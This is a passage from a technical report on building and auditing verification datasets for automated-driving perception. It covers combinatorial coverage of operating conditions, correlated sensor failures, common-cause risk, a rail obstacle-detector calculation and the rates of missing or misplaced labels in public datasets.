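The team then audited public datasets. These lacked detailed descriptions of weather or light, so the team used the labels that assign each pixel to a class, such as road, person or bus. Each class became a dimension with two values, present or absent, and counted as present if it filled about 50 pixels or more.

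For Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, this gave 34 dimensions and 2,244 pairs. The training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%. PICT proposed four additional records for the training set and five for the validation set. In a larger Audi dataset, known as AEV or A2D2, 10,557 images covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs.

Such percentages are easy to misread, because most of the missing pairs in the Cityscapes training set come from the way the dataset was set up. Three labels never vary: the recording car itself, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. A label that never varies loses at least two of its four combinations with every other label, so these three alone account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. Filling those gaps would do little for pedestrians. The absence of tunnels from the validation set was a more interesting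 gap.

The audit could also have missed serious gaps. None of the 34 labels describes rain or darkness, so a dataset could reach 100% coverage without any images taken on a rainy night. A distant person who fills 60 pixels counts as present, just like one on the crossing. Counting pairs of object classes is still useful, because objects block one another from view and resemble one another. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes LV-CIT, a later method that covers combinations of labels in classifiers that recognise several objects in one image.

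Diemert, Casey and Robertson applied combinatorial testing to whole driving situations. Their CACTus framework, introduced in 2023, systematically models the inputs in an ODD and derives a manageable set of scenarios. According to Stefani and colleagues, the work showed that combinatorial testing and expert judgement together can shrink the parameter space. Diemert and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting set has realistic proportions.

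### Do only a few conditions interact?

The case for a small t rests on experience with conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies, including ones of spacecraft and medical software, in which many errors depended on one input or a combination of two. This is plausible because programmers rarely write branches that depend on six conditions at once. A mistake in the branch for "rain and night", for example, appears whenever it rains at night, whatever the pedestrian is wearing.

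A neural network has no such branches; every condition changes the pixels, and small effects can add up. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90 in good conditions and adds anyone above 0.50 to the object list. Night, rain, a dark coat and a partly hidden body each lower the score by 0.11. Any three leave a score of 0.57, so the pedestrian stays on the list, but all four lower it to 0.46, and the pedestrian is dropped. A dataset that covers every combination of three conditions could miss this failure if no record combines all four.

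There is some recent evidence on whether real networks behave like this. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including an object detector on 1,000 urban driving images and a traffic sign classifier. They altered the test inputs in several ways, such as changing an image's brightness or blurring it, each at five levels of severity. Each alteration can also be absent, so three kinds give 6³ = 216 settings: one with no alteration, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three.

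The researchers measured accuracy in the first 91 settings and trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict accuracy in the other 125. They report an aggregate error below 7%, including when they extended the method to four alterations. For a group of severe settings that combine all three alterations, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

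This supports the idea that pairs carry much of the information, but it is weaker support for a pairwise verification dataset. Arif and colleagues tested many images in each setting, not one, and they predicted average accuracy. An error of several percentage points is too large when the limit is one miss in 10,000 approaches. Their alterations are also artificial, and a darkened photograph lacks the headlights and reflections of a real night.

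Accuracy fell and varied more widely as the number of combined alterations increased. In the paper's example, three alterations acting alone leave a model with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If they act independently, all three together leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Results for pairs of alterations can help to predict this drop, but a team that checks only whether each pair passes will not see how far accuracy falls with all three.

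Engineers can partly compensate through their choice of dimensions for the table. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that this choice determines what t-way coverage guarantees. At the crossing, engineers who suspect that rain and darkness are especially dangerous together could merge weather and light into one dimension with the values "dry day", "dry night", "rainy day" and "rainy night". Pairwise coverage would then also require a wheelchair user on a rainy night.

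That still depends on someone suspecting the interaction. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a criticism from earlier research that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine how much coverage is meaningful. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) makes the modest claim that the technique's concepts "can add confidence", and the evidence for neural networks does not justify a much stronger one.

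### One record per pair

In the set of 21 records, almost every combination of street condition and time of day occurs exactly once. In conventional software, one test of a combination can be enough, because a fault that depends on two inputs usually appears every time those inputs occur together. But if a detector misses 10% of pedestrians on icy streets at night, it has a 90% chance of passing a test on a single record of an icy night. One such record shows that the dataset includes the condition, but provides very little evidence of how well the detector performs in it.

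A failed test is also hard to interpret, because any of the record's 45 pairs could have caused the failure, as could some detail outside the table. Engineers have to vary one condition at a time to find the cause.

One remedy is to demand more records for each combination. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts give each value a weight. The required number of records for a combination is normally the product of its weights. If rain has a weight of 5 and night a weight of 4, the dataset needs 20 records of rainy nights. Twelve such records earn 12 of the 20 points, and 500 records earn no more than 20. For every group of k conditions, the measure adds up these capped counts and divides the sum by the total required:

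coverage = Σ min(records present, records required) / Σ records required

If all weights are 1, this is ordinary t-way coverage with k in place of t. For a larger table of twenty conditions with three values each, the formula gives only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs, compared with 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, complete states.

Cheng and colleagues built a tool that searches for the combination of conditions that would add most to the coverage, then generates a matching image with a driving simulator. Their example uses six conditions: the weather, the bend of the road, the number of lanes, the car's own lane, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. Five existing images left gaps in the coverage, which six generated images filled. The tool skipped one pair of values because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a single-lane road.

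*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar count to the training data for software that plans a car's path. The researchers set a minimum number of examples, n, for each type of traffic scene and calculate coverage as min(n, number found) / n. Since a busy intersection is harder to learn than a straight road, they multiply coverage by one minus a complexity score between 0 and 1. They report that the combined score correlates with how well a trained planner performs.

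Under this formula, however, a scene with a complexity of 0.4 can never score above 0.6, no matter how many examples the dataset contains, because coverage stops rising at n. The formula is intended to require more examples of complex scenes, but it would do so only if n rose with complexity. Neither the formula's minimum nor the weights of Cheng and colleagues are derived from a tolerable failure rate. Requiring 20 rainy nights is better than requiring one, but 20 are far too few to show that the car misses only one pedestrian in 1,000 on such nights.

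### Conditions that nobody listed

Full coverage of a list is not evidence that the list includes every relevant condition, as the scooter example showed. For instance, the Bosch table has no dimension for the child's distance from the car or for how much of the child a parked van hides, so a dataset could cover all 321 pairs with only unobstructed children ten metres away.

Another Bosch experiment measured how discovering such an omission late affects coverage. For 15 road and lane dimensions, 420 records covered all 6,604 pairs. The researchers then added road friction, with the values very low, low, normal and high, which raised the number of pairs to 7,088. Assuming that friction had been normal in all the existing records, 363 of the new pairs were missing, so coverage fell from 100% to 94.9%. PICT restored full coverage with 63 additional records.

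When the researchers instead assigned friction at random to the 420 records, nine of ten trials needed no new records and the tenth needed one. An unlisted condition therefore leaves fewer gaps in coverage if it happens to vary. That is a good reason to film many different crossings with different people, even when repeating one crossing would satisfy the table. Some gaps may remain, because conditions that are rare in traffic rarely appear by chance. Estimating how much remains unlisted requires statistical methods of a different kind.

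### Measuring coverage without fixed categories

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage of continuous conditions, such as rain intensity or the height of the sun, without dividing them into discrete values. They treat each record as a point in a space with one axis per condition. Hirschle and colleagues compared several such measures in 2024, and Stefani and colleagues summarise their findings.

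The simplest measure of coverage is the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. It shows how far the data extend but ignores gaps inside. Four recordings, one each in bright dry, bright wet, dark dry and dark wet conditions, enclose the whole range of light and rain even though none covers the conditions in between. Adding a recording there would not change the volume. The hull also becomes hard to compute when there are many axes.

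A second measure adds up the volumes of balls centred on each data point. The result depends heavily on the radius, which may have no obvious value, and can exceed 100%. Hirschle's team favoured kernel density estimation, which replaces each point with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. Low values show where data are thin, and the method works better with many axes.

Weissensteiner and colleagues (2023) instead group similar scenarios into clusters, so that engineers can test substantially fewer. According to Stefani and colleagues, this method does not account for interactions between conditions. All these approaches also require a meaningful measure of distance between records, which exists for two levels of rain but not for a pram and a wheelchair.

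### A stricter standard for collision avoidance

EASA's pairwise requirement is a minimum. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sets out a five-step procedure that aims to cover combinations of all the conditions, not just pairs. Engineers group related parameters, analyse how the remaining ones depend on each other, remove impossible or uncritical combinations, divide each parameter into intervals, and check whether every remaining combination contains at least one data point. The procedure requires 100% coverage. Stefani and colleagues present it as the counterpart to the pairwise coverage in LM-16, but it is much more demanding.

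The DLR team applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Intervals | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical speed of the other aircraft | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest point | 60 | 60 |
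| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then removed combinations that could not physically become dangerous within 10 seconds. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 533 feet in that time. If the other aircraft flies level and a near-collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, only encounters that begin within about 633 feet vertically can become dangerous. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

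The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%). Within the reduced list, it covered 2,001 combinations (2.62%). The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its breadth. The program also prints the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

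Most of the reduction came from treating two variables as fixed, which removed 99.7% of the combinations before any physical constraints were applied. The team justified this by noting that the other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios and that the previous advice does not describe the geometry of the encounter. A reader could object that full coverage of the reduced list would not test the network on other aircraft that climb, or detect errors that occur only after one particular piece of advice. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, because wrong advice could turn them back towards each other.

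The DLR team states that a combination counts as covered once it has been tested, whether or not the system behaves correctly, and calls the study a proof of concept. The method would be difficult to transfer to the pedestrian crossing. VerticalCAS works directly with the numerical variables being combined, whereas a table for the crossing only summarises an image, so countless different images share each row. The method also requires parameters that engineers can put in order. Time of day can be converted to a brightness scale, but a pedestrian's clothing or mobility aid cannot be ordered this way, and the team leaves such parameters to be treated separately.

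## Testing several sensors together

A table of operating conditions describes the street but not the signals that reach the car. On the same wet evening, headlight glare may wash out part of the camera image while the radar works normally and the lidar picks up echoes from spray. A verification dataset for a car with several sensors therefore needs signals recorded from them at the same moment, so that engineers can learn which disturbances occur and which occur together.

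### Disturbances of each sensor

Cameras, radars and lidars measure different things, so they fail for different reasons:

| Sensor | Disturbance | Effect on the signal | Possible error at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun | Glare saturates part of the image | Misses a pedestrian in front of the sun |
| Camera | Mud on the lens | Part of the image blurs or disappears | Misses anyone in that part |
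| Radar | Multipath reflection | The echo bounces off a parked van on its way back | Reports an object in the wrong place |
| Radar | Metal plate in the road | A strong echo drowns out weaker ones nearby | Reports an obstacle that isn't there, or misses a pedestrian beside the plate |
| Lidar | Spray or fog | Droplets reflect some of the light and scatter the rest | Reports a ghost object, or misses a distant pedestrian |

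Suppose four disturbances matter for each sensor. Counting the undisturbed state, each sensor has five states, so the three sensors have 5³ = 125 joint states. A team that disturbs one sensor at a time tests only 13 of these, the fully undisturbed state and the 12 with one disturbed sensor. Of the rest, 48 have two disturbed sensors and 64 have three. The team can use t-way coverage to reduce the number of joint states it has to test, treating each sensor's state as one dimension.

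However, the sensors' states are not independent. Fog affects the camera and the lidar at the same time, so a foggy image paired with a fog-free lidar point cloud is not a valid record. If engineers add artificial fog to existing recordings, they have to add it to every sensor's signal at a matching strength. Other pairs of states occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, low sun after a shower dazzles the camera while passing cars throw up spray in front of the lidar.

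In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) judge real-world tests to be pivotal because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in complex ways that are hard to simulate. When they wrote, even simulating radar reflections from motorway guardrails was still a research topic.

### Deriving disturbances from physical principles

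Carmakers in Japan have worked out a way to identify sensor disturbances by starting from how each sensor measures. For a radar, an engineer follows the wave from the antenna to the pedestrian and back, and asks at each step what could weaken it (rain), divert it (a van) or add a false echo (another car's radar). This lets engineers predict disturbances before anyone has recorded them, including rare ones they would miss by driving until something goes wrong.

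The best-known version of this approach is the *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). JAMA published the first edition in October 2020, added methods for evaluating sensors in the second, and extended the scenarios from limited-access highways to ordinary roads in the third. In the Japanese text, JAMA presents the approach after discussing the problems of two others, driving very long distances and classifying scenarios from accumulated data. The March 2026 edition, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), has an annex of principle models and evaluation scenarios for perception disturbances.

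ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) also has an annex on the physics-based approach. Separate annexes cover critical scenarios that arise from traffic, perception and vehicle control, with 21 pages on perception and six on traffic. All of these annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance rather than requirements. According to the scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies only to limited-access highways. A developer can therefore use its method for the pedestrian crossing but cannot claim that the standard covers that case.

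A list of disturbances has a stronger basis when it is derived from physics than when it relies on experts' memories. However, the derivation doesn't cover how a neural network responds to the disturbed signal. Optics can predict how much contrast a pedestrian loses in fog, but not whether the network will still detect them. Separate lists for each of the three sensors also don't show how often disturbances from different lists occur together.

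### Clocks and calibration

Before the perception function merges a camera detection with a cluster of lidar points, it must determine whether both come from the same person. This requires the time of each measurement and the direction each sensor was pointing.

Suppose the camera's timestamps are 50 milliseconds late. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 centimetres, which hardly matters. The car carrying the camera moves 69 centimetres at 50 km/h. If it is also turning at 30 degrees per second, it rotates by 1.5 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away by 79 centimetres to the side.

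Calibration values describe each sensor's position and orientation. A knock, years of vibration or a new windscreen can make these values wrong. An orientation error of one degree shifts the measured position of a pedestrian 30 metres away by 52 centimetres, about the width of a person. The lidar points from the pedestrian then fall beside the box drawn by the camera software, and the perception function may report two people or discard one of the measurements.

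Clock and calibration errors can also cancel each other out. In a car that turns at 20 degrees per second, a clock error of 50 milliseconds produces an angular error of one degree. If the camera is also misaligned by one degree, the two errors may cancel in left turns, and a dataset that contains only left turns would then reveal neither fault. In right turns the errors would then add up to two degrees, which is more than a metre at a distance of 30 metres.

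Engineers can test the effects of many timing and calibration errors with existing recordings by shifting the timestamps or altering the calibration values before replaying them. Combining five clock offsets with five calibration errors turns one recording into 25 tests, but they provide evidence about only one approach to the crossing. The original recording must be accurately synchronised and calibrated, or engineers won't know how much error the altered version contains. A test car recalibrated every morning also produces cleaner data than a customer's car will after three winters. The dataset requirements should therefore state how much drift the perception function must tolerate, and the car needs a way to detect when drift exceeds that limit.

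### Reusing recordings after a change

Hoss and colleagues define the perception subsystem as the sensors, their mounting positions and the software. A recording of raw signals reflects the sensors and their mounting but not the software that later processes it, so engineers can replay old recordings through new software. Hoss and colleagues review a white paper by a group of carmakers and suppliers, which recommends doing this after every update of the perception algorithm, provided developers validate the replay hardware and software.

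Even when the sensors stay the same, replay cannot show how new software would have changed the drive. If the new software detects the pedestrian earlier, the car would have braked earlier, and the later part of the recording would look different. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, consider this problem but still test their sensing system on recordings of human drivers, because they expect any reasonable way of driving to have only a minor effect on the distribution of situations.

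A change of hardware has a larger effect on the validity of existing recordings. Suppose a child 1.1 metres tall stands 30 metres from the sensor, two metres behind the one-metre-high bonnet of a parked car. A lidar on the roof, 1.8 metres above the road, has a clear line to the top 16 centimetres of the child. If the manufacturer moves the lidar to the radiator grille, 0.6 metres above the road, only 7 centimetres remain visible. With laser beams spaced 0.1 degrees apart vertically, about three beams hit the child from the roof but only one from the grille. Engineers cannot reliably convert a recording made from the roof into one made from the grille, because the result depends on the exact shape of the bonnet and the child.

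A software update can invalidate a recording just as a hardware change can, though less visibly. Suppliers often keep a sensor's built-in perception algorithm secret, so the carmaker may receive and store only the object list. If the supplier then updates the algorithm, the carmaker has no raw signal to replay through the new version.

The scenario descriptions, requirements and table of conditions remain usable after a hardware change. A team can find out which recordings also remain usable by mounting the old and new sensors on one car and comparing their signals on a sample of drives. Recordings from an unchanged camera can still be used to test the camera software alone, but not the fusion of all three sensors, because two signals from the old set and one from the new set were recorded at different times.

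### Multiplying failure rates

Testing would require much less driving if engineers could verify each sensor's channel separately and then calculate how often all the channels fail together. Mobileye researchers proposed this in 2017. Their target was a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for an accident caused by a sensing mistake or another technical failure. They calculated that testing for this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

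One design uses three separately engineered subsystems, each based on a different technology. Each subsystem classifies the situation as safe or dangerous, and the car treats it as safe if at least two subsystems do. A dangerous miss therefore requires at least two subsystems to miss the same danger. If each one misses with probability p, and the misses are independent, any given pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the probability of a dangerous miss is at most 3p². The same reasoning applies to ghosts, meaning false reports of danger, so the probability of either kind of error is at most 6p².

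The researchers allowed any two subsystems to fail together up to c times as often as they would if they were independent, which raises the bound to 6cp². If p is 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰. They concluded that around 10⁵ examples for each subsystem could replace 10⁹ for the whole system. With these exact figures, however, the bound is below 10⁻⁹ only if c is less than about 1.7.

They supported the assumption with examples from sensor physics, not with counts of joint failures. Radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expected the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report false ones caused by particles in the air. They therefore thought that even these two sensors' errors were probably close to independent. But dense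 fog also weakens the light that returns to the lidar from a distant pedestrian, so the lidar can miss the same person as the camera.

Under the voting rule, the car misses a pedestrian that only the camera detects, because the other two subsystems outvote it. A car that braked whenever any one subsystem reported danger would miss far fewer pedestrians, but it would also brake for every false detection.

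Many cars combine camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel, which *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes as the traditional design. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the software needs all three to build an accurate picture, so mud on the camera lens may degrade the whole result. Multiplying three separate failure rates does not give the failure rate of such a system, because it does not contain three separate detectors.

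### The effect of a small correlation

Suppose that two channels each miss a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 approaches. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of approaches, or one in 100 million. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.01, the second term is about 10⁻⁶, and the joint rate rises to about one in a million. A correlation that would look negligible in most statistics has made joint misses about 100 times more frequent. It means that for every 100 pedestrians the camera channel misses, the radar channel misses about one of them too.

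The correlation ρ is also easy to misread when the two channels have different miss rates. If one channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the other misses one in 100, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1. At that value, the weaker channel misses every pedestrian that the better one misses, so it adds no protection.

To rely on the figure of one in 100 million, engineers would have to show that ρ is close to zero. They can do this only by running both channels on the same approaches. The table gives the largest correlation that is still plausible if they find no joint miss, using the same 95% confidence as for the 30,000 approaches required earlier:

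| Approaches recorded with both sensors | Joint miss rate supported | Largest plausible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 150 million | 1 in 50 million | 0.0001 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0 |

The last row describes testing the complete system directly, which the separate tests were supposed to make unnecessary. Even if engineers accept twice the independent rate, they still need 150 million joint recordings.

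The engineers could reach the same number by examining only the approaches in which the camera channel missed the pedestrian and counting how often the radar channel missed the pedestrian too. To support a rate of one in 5,000, they need 15,000 camera misses with no radar miss among them. Since the camera channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000, they have to record 150 million approaches to find that many.

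The safety requirement for the crossing similarly assumes that the emergency brake fails independently of the perception function. Suppose the brake fails in one of every 1,000 approaches overall, but its failures have a correlation of 0.01 with the perception function's misses. The formula then gives about one collision in 307,000 approaches, which is 33 times the budget of one in 10 million. Both systems could pass all their separate tests without engineers noticing this.

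### Common causes

When one circumstance affects several channels, their failures become correlated, even if the channels are not connected to each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose heavy rain falls during 1% of approaches. Each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 200 in the rain and one in 20,000 in other weather, so each channel's overall miss rate is about one in 10,000. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same pedestrian in about one of 4 million approaches, almost always in the rain. This is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

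Weather is only one of the causes that can make several sensors fail together. A parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the lidar, and a dark coat can produce both a faint image and a weak lidar echo. The sensors may share a power supply, a clock or a mounting bracket. Development can also introduce shared causes. If annotators use camera images to label the training data for both sensors, any pedestrians they overlook will be missing from both sets of labels.

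Failures also persist over time. If low sun hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next, so multiplying miss rates across ten consecutive frames is the same mistake as multiplying them across two dazzled cameras. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore counts whole approaches to an obstacle, as the requirement for the crossing does. It calculates the expected number of collisions by multiplying the expected number of obstacles by the probability of hitting a given obstacle, so a developer can estimate the two factors from different data.

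### A worked example from rail

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculated the failure rate of a fused obstacle detector for driverless freight trains. The detector fails dangerously when it reports a clear track although an obstacle is present. They set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

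Their basic module has two camera channels. One uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network, or both use neural networks with different training. If either channel detects an obstacle, the module reports it. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, because published error rates at the time were no lower than 2%. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice a day. Three such modules feed another voter, which triggers an emergency stop whenever the modules disagree. The table adds figures for a single channel and for two modules, calculated from the same assumptions.

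| Design | Probability of a miss per encounter | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One camera channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two channels | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, but it used the same inputs, and their product is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Both versions give the same result for three modules, which is almost 300 times better than the target, so six mediocre camera channels appear to form an extremely reliable detector.

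Almost all of this improvement depends on independence. Peleska and colleagues assume that the channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, that the ordinary hardware and software contain no remaining design faults, and that the three modules differ in their training and recognition software. They acknowledge that fog, snow or a sandstorm can affect all the cameras at once, but they expect at least one of the two channels in a module to recognise the degraded images, for example because consecutive frames show no discernible shapes, and to trigger an emergency stop. A thinner fog that hides only distant obstacles might not trigger the stop, because nearby shapes would still be visible.

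Some correlation between the two channels of a module still leaves the hazard rate below the tolerable rate. With ρ = 0.1, a module misses 0.54% of obstacles instead of 0.16%, and three independent modules achieve 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But a common cause that makes all six channels miss the obstacle in just one of every 100,000 encounters raises the hazard rate to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the tolerable rate. To show that such causes stay within the limit, engineers would need about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss, which would take a single train more than 3,000 years to collect.

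Peleska and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two channels are independent. For each image, they identify the pixels essential to each channel's result, then apply a chi-squared test for dependence to the two sets of pixels. If the test finds a dependence, developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test result is weak evidence about joint misses. Two channels that work properly should rely on pixels from the same obstacle, so some dependence is desirable. Two channels can also use different parts of the image and still both fail to recognise a fallen tree.

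A more direct test is to count joint misses. On 10,000 independent images of obstacles, two channels that each have a 4% miss rate should both fail about 16 times if they are independent and about 54 times if their misses have a correlation of 0.1. Engineers could tell these cases apart with a dataset of realistic size. They could not test all three modules together this way, because the calculation predicts only four joint misses in a billion encounters.

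The published figures do not come from such a count. According to the report, no public image database of railway obstacles existed in 2023, and the team demonstrated its network analysis on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The hazard rate is therefore calculated on the assumption that the channels are independent, rather than measured from their actual behavior. Peleska and colleagues also note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. For errors caused by imperfect training, they use ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products.

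### Losing a sensor

A fused system also has to cope when sensors fail. With three sensors, there are six combinations in which one or two are lost. Engineers can test these cases by removing signals from complete recordings and running the perception function on the rest. They cannot infer the results from tests of the individual sensors, because a network trained on all three signals may rely almost entirely on the lidar for distances, and may perform worse when the lidar fails than a simpler network trained without it.

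Removing a sensor's signal is an easier test than degrading it, because the software can detect that no data is arriving. A camera with a thin film of dirt on its lens still delivers images at the normal rate, and the fusion software may give them full weight. The dataset therefore needs recordings in which some sensors are partly degraded while the others are running.

The problem is greatest for end-to-end systems, where one network turns sensor signals directly into driving decisions. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that such systems perform impressively in normal conditions but become less safe in unpredictable ways when bad weather, image distortions or sensor failures impair perception. According to the thesis, existing assessment methods do not show how the degradation spreads through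 the network to the driving decision. Engineers cannot test the sensor channels of such a system separately, because the network does not produce an intermediate object list for each sensor that they could check.

### Choosing between separate and joint tests

Separate recordings are enough for any claim about one channel, such as how far away the radar detects a pedestrian or how often the camera misses one in low sun. They are also the quickest way to find faults, since a miss in a single-sensor test has fewer possible causes. A claim about the fused output needs joint recordings, because errors in timing, alignment and merging occur only when the signals are combined.

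The claim that two separate channels rarely fail together lies between these cases. If the target is moderate, engineers can measure the joint miss rate directly and don't need to argue that the channels are independent. Supporting a joint miss rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 joint approaches, which is expensive but conceivable for a large fleet. Engineers are most tempted to multiply the channels' separate miss rates for targets such as one in 100 million, where they have the least chance of checking the result.

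Engineers can use joint recordings more efficiently by concentrating on known common causes of misses. If the two channels are independent in heavy rain, both should miss one pedestrian in 40,000 there. About 120,000 recorded approaches in heavy rain without a joint miss would support that figure. Since heavy rain accounts for about 99% of the predicted joint misses, this test covers the largest known part of the risk with far fewer than 300 million approaches. For other weather, the engineers would still rely on separate tests and the assumption of independence.

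This strategy works only for causes that someone has identified. Cars in service can help find other causes by saving a recording whenever one channel detects a pedestrian and another does not. Engineers can then look for conditions that weaken several channels, before those channels fail at the same time. However, the cars save no recording in the most dangerous case, when every channel misses the pedestrian, because the channels do not disagree.

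## Checking labels, reference measurements and simulated data

If every sensor channel misses a pedestrian, engineers can discover the miss only from the reference label. If the annotator also overlooked the pedestrian, the dataset records the crossing as empty, and the perception function passes the test when it reports nothing. A dataset can contain every listed combination of conditions and still give misleading results, because a coverage count relies on the labels and condition tags being correct.

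### How many objects the labels leave out

Finding out how many objects annotators overlook requires labelling the same images again, more carefully. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this for four widely used image datasets. Annotators searched each image in three rounds and marked even doubtful or partly visible objects. Others drew boxes around these objects, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. Finally, experts searched 500 or 600 images per dataset for visible objects that were missing from the old or new labels.

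| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

KITTI's figure is so high partly because its creators marked some regions "don't care" and left objects there unlabelled. Many of the other missing objects are small. If one counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the missing boxes amount to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

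*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, checked 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. It found 97 pedestrians with no label and 109 with badly fitting boxes. These 206 errors are more than 18% of the 1,102 labels and errors combined. The count excludes "don't care" regions, doubtful cases and anyone less than 25 pixels tall. With looser rules, the error rate rises to 49%.

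A label-error rate means little without the rule for which labels are counted, and that rule should follow from the safety requirement. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult standing 30 metres away is about 57 pixels tall, and a 1.1-metre child is about 37 pixels tall. An audit that ignores anything less than 40 pixels tall would leave out the child, even though the car at the crossing must detect the child at that distance.

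### Errors in lidar labels

Lidar labels can also leave out objects that matter. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) shows a truck within 25 metres of the recording car that a commercial labelling company had left unlabelled. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) reports that at least 5.69% of the lidar points in the nuScenes validation set have wrong labels. This figure comes from a rule that flags points outside a fixed range around the car, so it does not indicate label quality at 30 metres.

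A label can also be in the wrong place. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 experienced annotators relabelled five sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, producing three sets of labels for each sequence. Their boxes overlapped the published ones by only about 81%, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume. A sideways shift of 6 centimetres would reduce the overlap this much for a pedestrian's box 60 centimetres wide, as would a lengthwise shift of 47 centimetres for a car's box 4.5 metres long. Engineers cannot use such labels to verify a position requirement that is stricter than the labels' uncertainty.

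Much larger errors occur with fast objects. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings. A car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time, but annotators give all boxes in the scan the same timestamp. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated where each object was at the timestamp by fitting a physically plausible path to the lidar points from several scans. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, it found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel.

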